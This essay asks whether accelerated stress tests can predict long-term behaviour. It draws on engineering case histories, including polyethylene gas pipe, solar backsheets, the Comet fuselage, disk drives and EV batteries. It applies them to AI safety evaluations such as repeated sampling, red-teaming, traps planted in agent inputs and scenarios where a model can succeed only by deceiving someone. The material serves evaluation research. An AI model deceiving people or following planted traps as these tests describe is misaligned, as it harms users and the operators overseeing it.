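# Can stress-tested AI evaluations be extrapolated to long deployments and stronger models?

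## What is an accelerated test, and which AI evaluations resemble one?

An accelerated test is a trial in which engineers run a product more often, or under harsher conditions, than its owners will, to learn within weeks or months how and when it will fail. Manufacturers have run such tests for decades on bearings, adhesives, circuit boards and motor insulation. Developers of artificial intelligence now do something similar when they evaluate a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer requests and carry out tasks) before releasing it. These evaluations are short, often deliberately difficult tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers use the results to judge how it will behave over millions of future uses. Engineers rely on some accelerated tests for predictions and on others only for finding faults, so how much the engineering precedent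 supports the developers' judgments depends on which kind of test an evaluation resembles.

*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Hardly any components would fail in eight months of ordinary running, so engineers would learn little about when failures will occur. They therefore test outside use conditions, which are the conditions the product will meet in ordinary service. They make failures happen sooner by raising an accelerating variable, such as temperature, voltage or the rate of use.

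### Making a product fail sooner

The simplest method is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a bearing in a washing machine's agitator with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, meaning that half of these bearings fail within 12 years, or about 5,000 loads. A laboratory that runs 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, gets through those loads 14 times as fast, which cuts the median life to roughly 10 months. Engineers can learn a good deal from the first few failures, so they don't need to wait even that long.

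This assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace, which is reasonable only if the machine returns to its normal state between loads. A toaster that never cools down between slices will wear out in fewer slices. The error can also go in the opposite direction, since certain parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Some products have no idle time to remove. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing*, a software vendor's reference text, gives the example of computer servers, which already run more or less continuously, so testers have to use harsher conditions instead.

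Harsher conditions make parts fail sooner in two ways. Heat and humidity age a part faster by speeding up the chemical reactions that weaken a glued joint or grow a conducting filament across an insulator. Higher stress (more voltage, more pressure, wider temperature swings) leaves a smaller margin between the load on a part and its strength, so the part fails while it is still fairly strong. A single variable, such as voltage, can both speed up a reaction and strain the insulation. Escobar and Meeker caution that engineers may then lack the physical knowledge for an adequate model.

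Before choosing a variable, engineers need to know what they are trying to speed up. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a failure mode as the manner in which failure occurs, such as a valve not opening, an engine not starting, or a timeout in a program firing too early. The failure mechanism is the process that leads to the failure, which Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015) says may be physical, chemical, logical, or a combination of these. For example, an engine may fail to start because a contact has corroded or because a wire has snapped. Damp air speeds up the corrosion but has little effect on the wire. *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reproduction of a 2013 international standard, therefore states that each failure mode has its own acceleration factor.

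### From life in the test to life in use

The acceleration factor, AF, is life under use conditions divided by life under test conditions. The simplest model applies one factor to every lifetime:

T(test) = T(use) / AF

Here T(test) is how long a unit lasts in the test and T(use) is how long it would last in service. For the washing machine, AF is 112/8, or 14. The model requires the whole spread of lifetimes to stretch by this factor. If the weakest 1% of bearings fail within three weeks in the laboratory, the weakest 1% in people's homes must fail within 42 weeks, and the median lifetime must also be 14 times as long.

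With heat there are no loads to count, and the factor has to come from chemistry. The usual choice is the Arrhenius relation, which Svante Arrhenius found by observation in the late 1800s:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

In this formula, T_use and T_test are temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The activation energy Eₐ is roughly the energy a reaction needs to happen, k is Boltzmann's constant (about 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and exp[…] means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. A hotter test makes 1/T_test smaller and the power larger, so the factor rises steeply.

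The acceleration factor rises just as steeply with the activation energy, Eₐ, which is harder to determine than temperature. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a glued power element meant for use at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. Experience with the product put Eₐ between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts. The acceleration factor is 12.9 at 0.4, 24.5 at 0.5 and 46.4 at 0.6, so a thousand hours of testing could represent anything from a year and a half of service to more than five years. Even this range assumes that one slow step sets the rate of degradation. If two reactions with different activation energies both contribute to failure, heat speeds them up by different amounts and no single factor describes the result.

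Real test data also have gaps. In another of Escobar and Meeker's cases, engineers wanted to know whether an electronic device would meet its target over 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. During the test, 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C, and none of 30 at 10 °C. The surviving units are censored, meaning that the test ended before they failed, so engineers know only that each would have lasted longer than it ran. Standard methods still use this information. But no units failed at 10 °C, the one temperature that mattered to customers, so the prediction depends almost entirely on a line that the engineers fitted through the hotter groups.

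Any prediction over time also depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. It rises when parts wear out. When it is constant, an old unit is as good as a new one. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, notes that replacing such units ahead of time therefore wastes money. The distinction matters for AI models too, since it is far from obvious that they wear out.

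### Tests that predict and tests that only find faults

The quantitative tests described so far estimate life or failure rates in use. Engineers also run qualitative accelerated tests, but only to find weaknesses to fix. The best known is HALT, in which testers expose a few units to increasing heat, vibration and rapid temperature changes until something breaks. They trace the cause, strengthen the weak part and repeat the test. This typically takes about three days. Many engineers read the acronym as "highly accelerated life test", but in the standard adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards the L stands for "limit", and a note describes the older name as an error. HALT shows how much stress a design can bear but doesn't estimate how long it will last.

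Escobar and Meeker think it very risky, at the least, to predict behaviour in normal use from such tests, and the National Research Council panel likewise ruled out HALT results as a basis for assessing reliability. The failures may be artefacts of the test, because a product under extreme stress can break in ways it never would in service. Escobar and Meeker cite a published case in which a manufacturer spent heavily to remove such a failure mode. Engineers also change the product in response to what they find, so the data describe a design that the manufacturer won't sell.

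In *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Thomas examines claims that a product is reliable because a handful of units survived one very high stress. Such claims depend on knowing how the probability of failure varies with stress, which is often unknown. Testing at a single stress level can't establish that relationship, since any number of lines pass through one point. ReliaSoft says at least two elevated levels are needed and cautions that uncertainty grows as the test moves further from use conditions.

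The National Research Council panel found quantitative accelerated tests most useful where one failure mode predominates and depends on one kind of stress, which is why engineers mostly apply them to components rather than whole systems. A language model that answers questions on every subject, writes code and operates other software is much more like a whole system than a component.

### Where AI evaluations fit

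*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) considers whether each of the engineers' methods carries over to AI. One method, using the system more often, carries over easily. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will show its failures sooner than one that covers 20, other things being equal, and a standalone program can run as fast as the computers allow.

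For language models, the closest equivalent is repeated sampling. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt (the user's request) can bring a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Safety benchmarks usually try each prompt only once or a few times. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries will give none in three tries 97% of the time. To address this, Broadwater (2026) explicitly adapted the engineers' method in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. He took about 90 prompts based on an existing safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and scored several models on them in the usual way, with three samples per prompt. Then he sampled the same prompts many more times. Models with similar scores on the usual test had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.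 *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a second paper on the method, reports that the measured rates stabilize only after a moderate number of samples.

Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. He assumes no wear, and he calls the test accelerated only because it gathers evidence faster. He concedes that responses from a deployed system may be correlated, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

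I would not press the likeness to the washing machine too far, one might say, and the numbers explain why.

A bearing in a laboratory test goes through as many loads as a bearing in household use does in its lifetime, but in less time. No evaluator can test a model with millions of users on as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than the scale of deployment. Sampling one prompt a thousand times also doesn't show how the model responds to prompts that no tester thought to write.

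Broadwater's method also involves higher stress. He repeats the sampling at several settings of the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature τ, the odds of one candidate word against another are exp[(s₁ − s₂)/τ], where s₁ and s₂ are the scores the model assigns to the two words. This has the same mathematical form as the exponential in the Arrhenius relation, with τ in place of physical temperature. An evaluator can therefore calculate exactly what a change of temperature does to the odds for a single word. But a harmful answer may run to hundreds of words, each dependent on the ones before, and no similar formula converts its frequency at one temperature into its frequency at another.

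Broadwater also combines different failure modes, counting as a failure every response that the grader does not label safe and coherent, including gibberish. A higher temperature could produce more gibberish without changing the rate of harmful instructions. If each failure mode needs its own acceleration factor, a combined count is not enough to estimate those factors.

Most AI stress tests apply stress through the system's input or surroundings. *Statistical Perspectives* suggests testing with noisy data, adversarial inputs (designed by an attacker to cause errors), situations not covered by the training data and, for face recognition, identical twins. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend the list to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. They propose planting traps in the material an agent reads, corrupting its memory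 or making its tools crash. High-pressure scenarios are also tests of this kind, such as a story in which the model can reach its goal only by deceiving someone.

These tests resemble overstress in the laboratory, with the large difference that pressure on a model has no unit. An engineer knows that the oven is 70 degrees hotter than the place where the product will work, but nobody can say how many times more tempting a scenario is than an ordinary working day. *Statistical Perspectives* identifies the acceleration factor as the key thing still to model if such tests are to predict normal use. Five years later, Pan and colleagues set a more modest goal that needs no acceleration factor. They aim to see how a system degrades and to check that its operators can detect, contain and recover from failures.

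Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for any input that makes a model misbehave, is closest to HALT. Broadwater points out that because the searchers adapt their attempts until something works, the results expose worst cases but don't give a meaningful failure frequency. Developers then retrain the model or tighten its filters, which Pan and colleagues count as repairs. As with HALT, the product improves, but its failure rate in ordinary use is still unknown.

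That leaves ageing. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and in most products these stay fixed after release. The weights don't wear out, and *Statistical Perspectives* expresses doubt that accelerated ageing applies to software at all. But the weights are only part of the system people use, and other parts can change over time. The model's context, the text it is processing, grows during a conversation. An agent may keep notes between sessions, and its future behaviour can depend on task lists, permissions and credentials accumulated over months. The documents it searches and the tools it calls change as well. In some newer systems even the weights change, because the system learns from its own experience in use.

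So an AI system's hazard rate can vary over time even though nothing in it wears out. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of long conversations under adversarial pressure that measured time in turns rather than hours. Abrupt shifts of meaning sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer. Evaluators can fill a system's memory with invented notes and observe the effect, but they have no established way to make one week of testing equivalent to six months of accumulated history.

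### Four extrapolations

A developer who forecasts from evaluation results can extrapolate beyond the test in four directions. The evidence differs for each, and a test that supports extrapolation in one direction may be useless for another.

| Extrapolation | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator wants to know | Nearest engineering case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: to more uses | Failures in thousands of responses | Failures in millions or billions | Running a machine through more cycles |
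| Conditions: to other settings | Behaviour under attack, pressure or staged tasks | Behaviour with ordinary users and tools | Testing at high stress, predicting at normal stress |
| Duration: to longer operation | Behaviour over minutes or hours | Behaviour over long tasks and months of service | Predicting years of ageing from weeks |
| Capability: to a stronger model | Results from today's model | Behaviour of its successor | Predicting a new design from tests of an old one |

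A single forecast often combines several kinds of extrapolation. Suppose a developer runs a two-hour simulated task 500 times and concludes that an agent is safe for a year of office work. The developer has extrapolated in volume, conditions and duration, and an error in any of the three is enough to invalidate the conclusion.

Extrapolating to a stronger model differs from extrapolating to more uses, other settings or longer operation, which all involve the same model. The scale model depends on that sameness, because T(test) and T(use) are two lifetimes of the same product. Escobar and Meeker stress that predicting ordinary use from any accelerated test takes strong assumptions, but a forecast about a stronger model also replaces the thing tested. It is like using oven data on last year's adhesive to predict how long this year's will last. Pan and colleagues call for measured results on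 the exact configuration that goes into service, and for new tests of the affected parts after even a change to a prompt or a tool. A successor model has new weights and usually new abilities.

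## Where did predictions from accelerated ageing tests go wrong?

Engineers have been extrapolating from harsh tests for so long that many of their predictions can now be compared with what happened in use, a comparison called a field check. Pipe that manufacturers rated in the 1960s has since spent decades underground, and the owners of solar farms and data centres know what broke and when. In all five cases below, the field check showed that the prediction was wrong. The cases therefore can't show how often accelerated tests mislead, but they help explain how it happens.

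### Plastic gas pipe

US gas companies adopted plastic pipe in the 1960s because it was cheap and light and did not corrode. They had about 9,200 miles of it in 1965 and about 215,000 miles by 1982, most of it polyethylene. After a series of explosions, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, reviewed how manufacturers had rated the pipe's strength. In *Brittle-like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), it concluded that manufacturers had probably overrated the strength of much of the pipe they sold from the 1960s to the early 1980s.

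A trade group, soon renamed the Plastics Pipe Institute (PPI), issued the rating procedure in January 1963. A manufacturer put pipe samples under internal pressure at 73 °F (23 °C) and recorded how long each one took to rupture. Some samples under high stress burst within 10 hours. The manufacturer then tried lower stresses until at least one sample had lasted 10,000 hours, a little over a year. The ruptures fell close to a straight line when stress and time were both plotted on logarithmic scales. The manufacturer fitted that line and extended it to 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The stress at that point became the material's long-term strength.

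A straight line on such a graph is a power law:

S = A × t⁻ᵇ

Here S is the stress in the pipe wall that the material can bear for t hours, and A and b are constants from the fit. The equation implies that strength falls by the same percentage every time the duration grows tenfold. Suppose a material can bear 1,800 pounds per square inch for 1,000 hours and 1,700 for 10,000 hours. The equation then predicts about 1,605 for 100,000 hours. PPI would have put this material in its 1,600 category, and gas companies would have multiplied that by a design factor (0.32 at the time of the NTSB's report) to get a permissible wall stress of 512 pounds per square inch. The design factor had to cover imprecision in the procedure, variation between batches, rough handling, changes of temperature, and loads from outside the pipe.

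The procedure required manufacturers to submit every valid rupture, test a minimum number of samples and lots, and pass statistical checks on scatter and fit. But those checks applied only to the first 10,000 hours, so even a line that fit the data well might not stay straight for the next 90,000.

The straight line fitted to short tests often didn't hold over longer times. In most of the short tests the pipe ballooned and tore, which engineers call a ductile failure. In longer tests some samples failed through a narrow slit, with hardly any stretching, because a small crack had started and grown slowly through the wall. The PPI procedure used one line for both kinds of failure, but the slit failures belong to a second zone, in which strength falls much faster. When this zone begins depends on the brand of polyethylene. If it begins after 10,000 hours, a year of testing at room temperature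 produces a good straight line with no sign of the faster decline. Two papers, in 1963 and 1971, had already suggested a downturn of this kind.

The tests also applied only internal pressure. A buried pipe may be stressed by a rock pressing on it, soil settling beneath it, or a bend where it joins a steel main. By 1970 engineers had reported that failures in the field frequently involved such loads and rarely came from internal pressure alone. Designers had no easy way to measure these loads. Many also believed that plastic would stretch slightly wherever stress was high and so spread the load, because it had stretched enormously in short laboratory tests. Those tests did not reveal the slow cracking, and they also gave designers a reason to neglect the loads that cause it. Designers of cast-iron pipe, who knew that their material was brittle, calculated outside loads directly.

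On October 17, 1994, a gas explosion in Waterloo, Iowa, destroyed a building, killed six people and injured seven. The gas came from a half-inch polyethylene pipe, made in 1970, that had cracked next to its connection to a steel main. In November 1996, propane from a cracked pipe exploded in San Juan, Puerto Rico, killing 33 people and injuring 69. The ground had apparently settled unevenly under the badly supported pipe, which put long-term stress on a joint.

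The Waterloo pipe had lasted 23 years, about twice the 100,000 hours that the rating covered, so the prediction arguably held for that pipe. But gas companies bought pipe to leave in the ground for decades, and the gap between the line and the real strength widens after 100,000 hours. Other pipe of the same brand failed sooner. Its manufacturer only began production in 1970, and by the end of 1979 cracks in the brand had caused two accidents in Illinois.

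### The data that nobody submitted

The resin in the Waterloo pipe came from Union Carbide. The company began testing a pilot batch in June 1968 and started selling the resin with fewer results than the PPI procedure required, relying partly on its tests of a similar black resin for water pipe. NTSB investigators read the laboratory notebooks and found adverse results for the black resin that Union Carbide had not sent to PPI, which did not audit companies' submissions. The employee in charge of the data thought he could discard results that he judged unrepresentative of the material. Union Carbide has argued that the missing results may have been invalid for reasons such as experimental error or unfinished tests.

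It is unclear how much this mattered. Union Carbide later ran the full number of tests on the resin it was actually selling, and the results supported the original rating, so a complete and honest file would probably have earned the resin the same rating. The notebooks also showed that the resin switched early from ductile to brittle failure. This was the real warning, but the procedure did not require anyone to act on it.

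One customer, the Minneapolis gas company Minnegasco, found the weakness through its own tests. It tested pipe at 100 °F (38 °C) as well as at 73 °F, and continued past the required 1,000 hours until the samples failed. None of the pipe made from this resin could consistently last 1,000 hours at the higher temperature. Minnegasco rejected the resin in March 1972, twenty-two years before the Waterloo explosion. The Iowa company that installed the Waterloo pipe had no testing programme and relied on the seller's claims about the pipe's quality.

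### Hotter tests

Testing at higher temperatures, as Minnegasco did, can help solve this problem. By the early 1980s the industry had recognised that heat makes brittle failures happen sooner, so a downturn that might take many years to appear at 73 °F shows up during a warmer test. Engineers can run the same rupture test at several temperatures, see where each line bends, and calculate when the bend would come at 73 °F. From January 1986 PPI dropped any material whose line did not stay straight for 100,000 hours at that temperature.

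A 1985 paper that the NTSB describes checked this criterion against field experience with six polyethylene pipe materials. It used hot tests to judge whether each material would keep to a straight line for 100,000 hours. The materials that kept to the line had "known good" field performance over as much as 20 years, while those that departed from it had "known poor" or "questionable" records. This is about as direct a field check as the history of accelerated testing offers, and it favours the hotter test. But it covered only six materials, the field grades were one author's verbal judgments, and the pipes already had their reputations when he made the comparison.

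Manufacturers kept the old assumption for longer when quoting strengths at 140 °F (60 °C), extending a 10,000-hour line to 100,000 hours without checking for a bend. PPI did not end this practice until a new rule took effect in January 1999. None of the new rules helped with pipe already in the ground. The Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), then the federal pipeline regulator, warned gas companies about that pipe in an advisory bulletin, RSPA's *Potential Failures Due to Brittle-Like Cracking of Older Plastic Pipe*.

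Gas companies' own records also made the problem hard to notice. After the explosion, the Waterloo operator tried to find out whether that brand leaked more than others. Its leak database recorded that a pipe was plastic but not who had made it, so the operator had to match leaks to purchase records, which took several months. The brand had a significantly higher failure rate. Federal accident data were too limited for the NTSB to estimate how common brittle cracking was nationally, so it asked operators. Three of the four with adequate records ranked brittle cracking second among causes of failure in their plastic pipe. Experts also ranked it second, behind damage from digging.

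Modern pipe is much better. Boros (2025), in *A Sustainable 100-Year Design Life with HDPE Pressure Pipe*, describes a current grade for which manufacturers must show no switch to brittle failure before 50 years. Samples must also last at least 500 hours in a test that notches, heats and pulls the plastic. Two samples of the Waterloo pipe lasted 0.6 and 0.7 hours in the same kind of test. Boros, who works for a pipe manufacturer, argues that the new grade supports a design life of more than 100 years. Nobody has been able to check that figure in the field, because polyethylene pipe has been in use for only a little over 60 years. He acknowledges that service life, unlike design life, can't be known until it has been observed.

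### Solar panels that passed every test separately

The pipe tests left out one kind of load. The standard tests for solar backsheets included heat, damp and ultraviolet light, but still gave no warning of failure.

A backsheet is the plastic film on the rear of a solar panel. It insulates the electrical parts, and if it cracks, the panel can arc or give someone a shock. In the 2010s manufacturers began to use a cheaper, more recyclable film with three polyamide-based layers, known as AAA. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) calls the outcome "an unmitigated disaster". Panels with a total capacity of at least 12 gigawatts had AAA backsheets. Panels typically carry a warranty of 25 to 30 years, but widespread cracking appeared after as little as four years outdoors, and the failure rate passed 90%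 within seven. The film's manufacturer went bankrupt, which complicated the warranty claims.

The conventional tests, such as those in the international standard for panels, did not reproduce the cracks. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures*, a paper from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and partners, explains that these tests lacked the necessary combination or sequence of stresses.

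Owen-Bellini and colleagues worked out why the combination of stresses matters. Ultraviolet light oxidizes the surface of the polyamide film, making it less tough, and a network of fine cracks forms. The film lies over raised metal ribbons that connect the solar cells, and in cold weather it shrinks and pulls tight across them. A fine crack in the weakened surface then opens and runs through the whole film. The weakened film may hold together if the cold never pulls on it, and a film that hasn't been exposed to ultraviolet light is still tough when the cold does.

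Their combined test exposes small four-cell panels in a single chamber to temperatures from −20 to 90 °C, humidity from 28 to 95%, artificial sunlight on both faces, water spray, voltage and mechanical pushing. The designers try to keep each stress at a level that could occur outdoors, so that the test doesn't cause failures that would never happen there. After 184 days, one panel had cracks right through its backsheet.

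That reproduced the failure mode, but the same crack could have had a different cause. So the researchers compared the test samples with backsheets from four panels that had aged outdoors, and found the same kinds of oxidation and structural change in both. However, the film from a panel in Rome had cracked in the gaps between cells, while the laboratory sample cracked over the ribbons, as some other panels had done in service. A computer model indicated that the test also strains the film between cells, but less strongly. The researchers also knew which failure they were looking for, so they have good evidence that the combined test would have caught AAA but much less evidence about whether it would catch the next bad material.

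An accelerated test can draw attention to the wrong failure by causing damage that rarely occurs in use. In *Material characterization of seven photovoltaic backsheets using seven accelerated test conditions*, Uličná, Arnold and colleagues report that the polyester core of conventional backsheets, the protective films on the back of solar panels, crumbled after 4,000 hours of "damp heat", a standard test at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity. Yet one of those designs has been used on roofs and in solar farms since the 1980s with very few problems. This polyester softens into a rubbery state at about 80 °C, and water then breaks its molecules apart more easily. At 65 and 45 °C the researchers saw almost no change. The most severe damage in the seven tests came from ultraviolet light with water spray at only 60 °C, and it mainly affected polyamide and polyolefin films.

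### The Comet's strengthened fuselage

The de Havilland Comet was the first pressurized jet airliner, and two Comets broke up in flight within three months in 1954. One fell near Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The other fell near Naples after 900 pressurized flights, with 21 people aboard. The manufacturer's fatigue test had lasted 16,000 cycles.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes the aircraft's pressure tests. The normal difference between cabin and outside pressure, P, was about 8.25 pounds per square inch. The rules required a proof test to 1.33P. De Havilland wanted a bigger margin, so it took a test section to between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly over P another 2,000 times. New fatigue requirements began to appear in the summer of 1953, when Comets were already in service. The company then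 cycled the same specimen between zero and P until a crack at the corner of a window ended the test at 16,000 cycles. The target life was 10,000 cycles, so the margin seemed comfortable. Some accounts give a different total, such as the 18,000 cycles in the Japanese Failure Knowledge Database, which matches the 16,000 plus the earlier 2,000.

De Havilland's earlier overpressure had strengthened the test specimen at its weakest points, the corners of its nearly square windows. Stress concentrated there, and at 2P it was high enough to deform the metal permanently. This deformation, called cold-working, made the metal more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had been taken to 2P, so none had been strengthened in this way.

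After the crashes, investigators put a Comet from the fleet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to imitate flights. It failed at a corner of an escape hatch after about 3,060 cycles, of which 1,230 were real flights. The original specimen had therefore lasted roughly five times as long as this aircraft, and more than twelve times as long as the one that crashed near Elba. Investigators could not recover enough of the Naples wreckage for a definite finding, but they thought the same explanation fitted. The spread among ordinary Comets also matters, because the safe life of an airliner depends on the earliest failure. *Comet Inquiry*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes a lawyer asking a government expert what safe life he would infer from a fuselage that failed at 9,000 hours. The expert answered, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth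 flying at all," since if one specimen fails at 9,000 hours, others will fail much earlier.

A later test showed that the type of loading had mattered too. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, cycled another ex-service Comet with cabin pressure alone, whereas the earlier tank test had also bent the wings. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles. The first failure came after about twice as many cycles as in the aircraft with wing loads, and cracks grew about a quarter as fast. The comparison covered only two aircraft, and Atkinson and colleagues called their data meagre, but they concluded that the usual simplifications in a fatigue test are likely to overestimate how long the aircraft will last in service.

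From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete pressure cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. Both conditions seem to be a response to the Comet. According to a letter in the IMechE's *Readers letters* that quotes the inquiry, de Havilland's specimen was only the front part of the cabin.

### Disk drives and the million-hour lifetime

In the mid-2000s, disk drive datasheets typically listed a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours. This figure is the inverse of a failure rate. Manufacturers didn't expect a drive to run for a million hours, which is 114 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so a million hours corresponds to 0.88% of drives failing each year, and 1.5 million hours to 0.58%. Manufacturers estimate the rate from accelerated tests or from field data on earlier products.

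*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared these promises with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. Customers replaced an average of about 3% of drives less than five years old each year, 3.4 times the higher datasheet rate. Rates ranged from 0.5% to 13.5% across different groups of drives.

Some of the gap could arise because customers replace drives that aren't broken. One manufacturer had reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives, which could explain much of the difference. Schroeder and Gibson therefore scaled their replacement rates down to 57% of the original values, but in most cases the results were still more than twice the datasheet figure. Customers and manufacturers may also set different thresholds for calling a drive faulty, so definitions explain some of the discrepancy, but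 probably not all of it.

The predicted timing of failures was also wrong. A single annual failure rate implies that the rate stays roughly constant. The usual model has some early failures, then several years at a steady rate, then wear-out after about the fifth year. In the records, replacement rates rose from the beginning. At one site that kept logs for five years, the first-year rate was close to the datasheet rate, so a check after twelve months would have supported the forecast. The rate nearly doubled in the second year and was 7 to 10 times the datasheet rate by the fourth and fifth years.

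Failures also came in clusters. If drives failed independently at a steady rate, that site should have had 20 or more replacements in less than 0.24% of months. It had them in nearly 20%. The rising failure rate explains part of this, but the clustering remained when Schroeder and Gibson looked at single years. Drives in one machine room share the same heat, power and handling. Anyone who keeps copies of data on several drives and calculates the risk of losing two at once from the average failure rate will underestimate it.

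The cause of the excess is less certain than in the pipe or Comet cases, because replacement logs don't include the manufacturers' test data. Schroeder and Gibson point out that the tests assume certain temperatures, workloads and handling, which real data centres may not match. They also found that expensive drives did no better than cheap ones. This may mean that operating conditions mattered more than components, though they had too little data to rule out bad batches.

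### Batteries that outlasted the test

The errors described so far all made products look more durable than they were, but the standard test for electric-car batteries has underestimated their durability, at least for some kinds of driving.

Laboratories usually age a battery by draining it at a constant current, recharging it, and repeating this as fast as is practical. Real drivers accelerate, brake (which recharges the battery slightly), and leave the car parked for most of the day. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The researchers ran 92 commercial cells for more than two years on four types of discharge, from constant current to patterns recorded in real cars (Stanford University, *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than expected*, 2024). Cells lasted longer on more realistic patterns, completing up to 38% more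 full cycles before the end of their life than cells discharged at constant current, with the same average current and voltage range.

The paper originally converted this into a lifetime underestimate of up to 195,000 miles. The *Erratum* (2025) corrected the unit to kilometres, which makes the underestimate up to about 121,000 miles.

The result surprised the Stanford team, because battery researchers had long assumed that bursts of acceleration harm batteries. The team also found that for private cars that spend most of their time parked, ageing while idle matters more than the number of cycles. Accelerated cycling fits ten years of cycles into much less time by removing the idle hours, but the laboratory can't speed up the ageing that happens during those hours. The supplement to *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* also shows that cells deteriorate faster when they rest at a high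 charge.

This result doesn't provide a general correction factor. *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated fast, aggressive highway driving with constant power at the same average of 7 watts, and the batteries wore out sooner under the driving load. The cells, the severity of the load and the temperatures all differed from the Stanford experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other. But realistic loads can evidently either lengthen or shorten a battery's life, and the average load isn't enough to predict which.

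*Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (Zhao and Træholt, 2026) compares laboratory data with records from an electric-vehicle fleet. Cells of one type had kept 81% of their capacity under standard cycling and 87% under a simulated drive cycle, while the fleet's batteries, of a related chemistry, had a median of 89%. These figures come from different stages of ageing, so they are weak evidence about which test is closer to real use. The variation within the fleet is more informative. Vehicles with similar mileage differed widely in battery health, and 57% of charges ended at or above 95% full, which is a bad level to leave a battery at. No single laboratory cycle represents how all the owners used their cars. Zhao and Træholt regard laboratory tests as necessary but not sufficient for claims about use, and recommend that researchers report the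 pattern of charging, discharging and rest along with the lifetime they measured.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Cause of the error | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| A second failure mechanism took over after the period tested | Gas pipe |
| Testers left out a stress, or applied stresses separately that act together in use | Gas pipe, backsheets and, to a lesser extent, the Comet |
| The specimen differed from the product on sale | The Comet |
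| The pattern of use differed from the pattern in the test | Batteries and probably disk drives |
| The forecast assumed a steady failure rate, but the rate rose with age | Disk drives |
| Someone left out unfavourable results | Gas pipe, though the effect on the rating is doubtful |

This table leaves out small samples. They added uncertainty, most obviously for the Comet, but more of the same testing would not have corrected any of these predictions. A thousand extra pipe samples at 73 °F would have located the straight line more precisely but would not have revealed the bend. Ten more fuselages would have helped de Havilland only if it had not overpressured them first. The errors emerged when investigators changed the test, for example by adding heat, combining stresses or using a fresh specimen, or when they checked the field record.

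A severe test also doesn't guarantee a cautious answer, because a product can survive it and still fail in normal use. De Havilland exceeded the required pressure, which made its result less cautious. Damp heat destroyed backsheets that had a good record outdoors, while the conventional tests failed to reproduce the cracking of AAA backsheets.

Of the four extrapolations, the pipe case mainly involves duration, the backsheets and batteries mainly involve conditions, and the disk drives involve both. None of these failures came from extrapolating to more uses of the same product under the same conditions, though the clustering of disk failures shows the risk of treating a million uses as a million independent draws. Extrapolation to a more capable successor has no close counterpart here. The nearest is Union Carbide's reliance on its black resin to support the sale of a new one, though the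 company at least knew how the two recipes differed.

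## Under what conditions is an accelerated test a valid basis for prediction?

Engineers have no single agreed checklist for deciding whether an accelerated test supports a prediction. Escobar and Meeker offer some guidelines, and the failures of gas pipe, backsheets and the Comet suggest further requirements. Together they give eight validity conditions:

1. The product fails by the same mechanism in the test as in use. Otherwise the engineers are timing the wrong process.
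2. There is a justified relation between stress and failure. Engineers need one to convert hours in the test into years of service, and a curve that happens to fit the test data is not enough.
3. The test units are like those deployed. A difference in material, manufacture or design can change how long a unit lasts.
4. The test conditions include the stresses of use, in combination and in order. Some failures need two stresses at once, or one after the other.
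5. The unit neither reacts to being tested nor is altered by earlier tests. If it does or is, its behaviour in the test may differ from that of an identical unit in service.
6. The pattern of failure over time is known. A failure rate measured early in life applies later only if engineers know how the hazard rate changes.
7. Testers observe enough failures. Without them, the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed model.
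8. Someone has made a field check, because a mistaken assumption may leave no trace in the test data.

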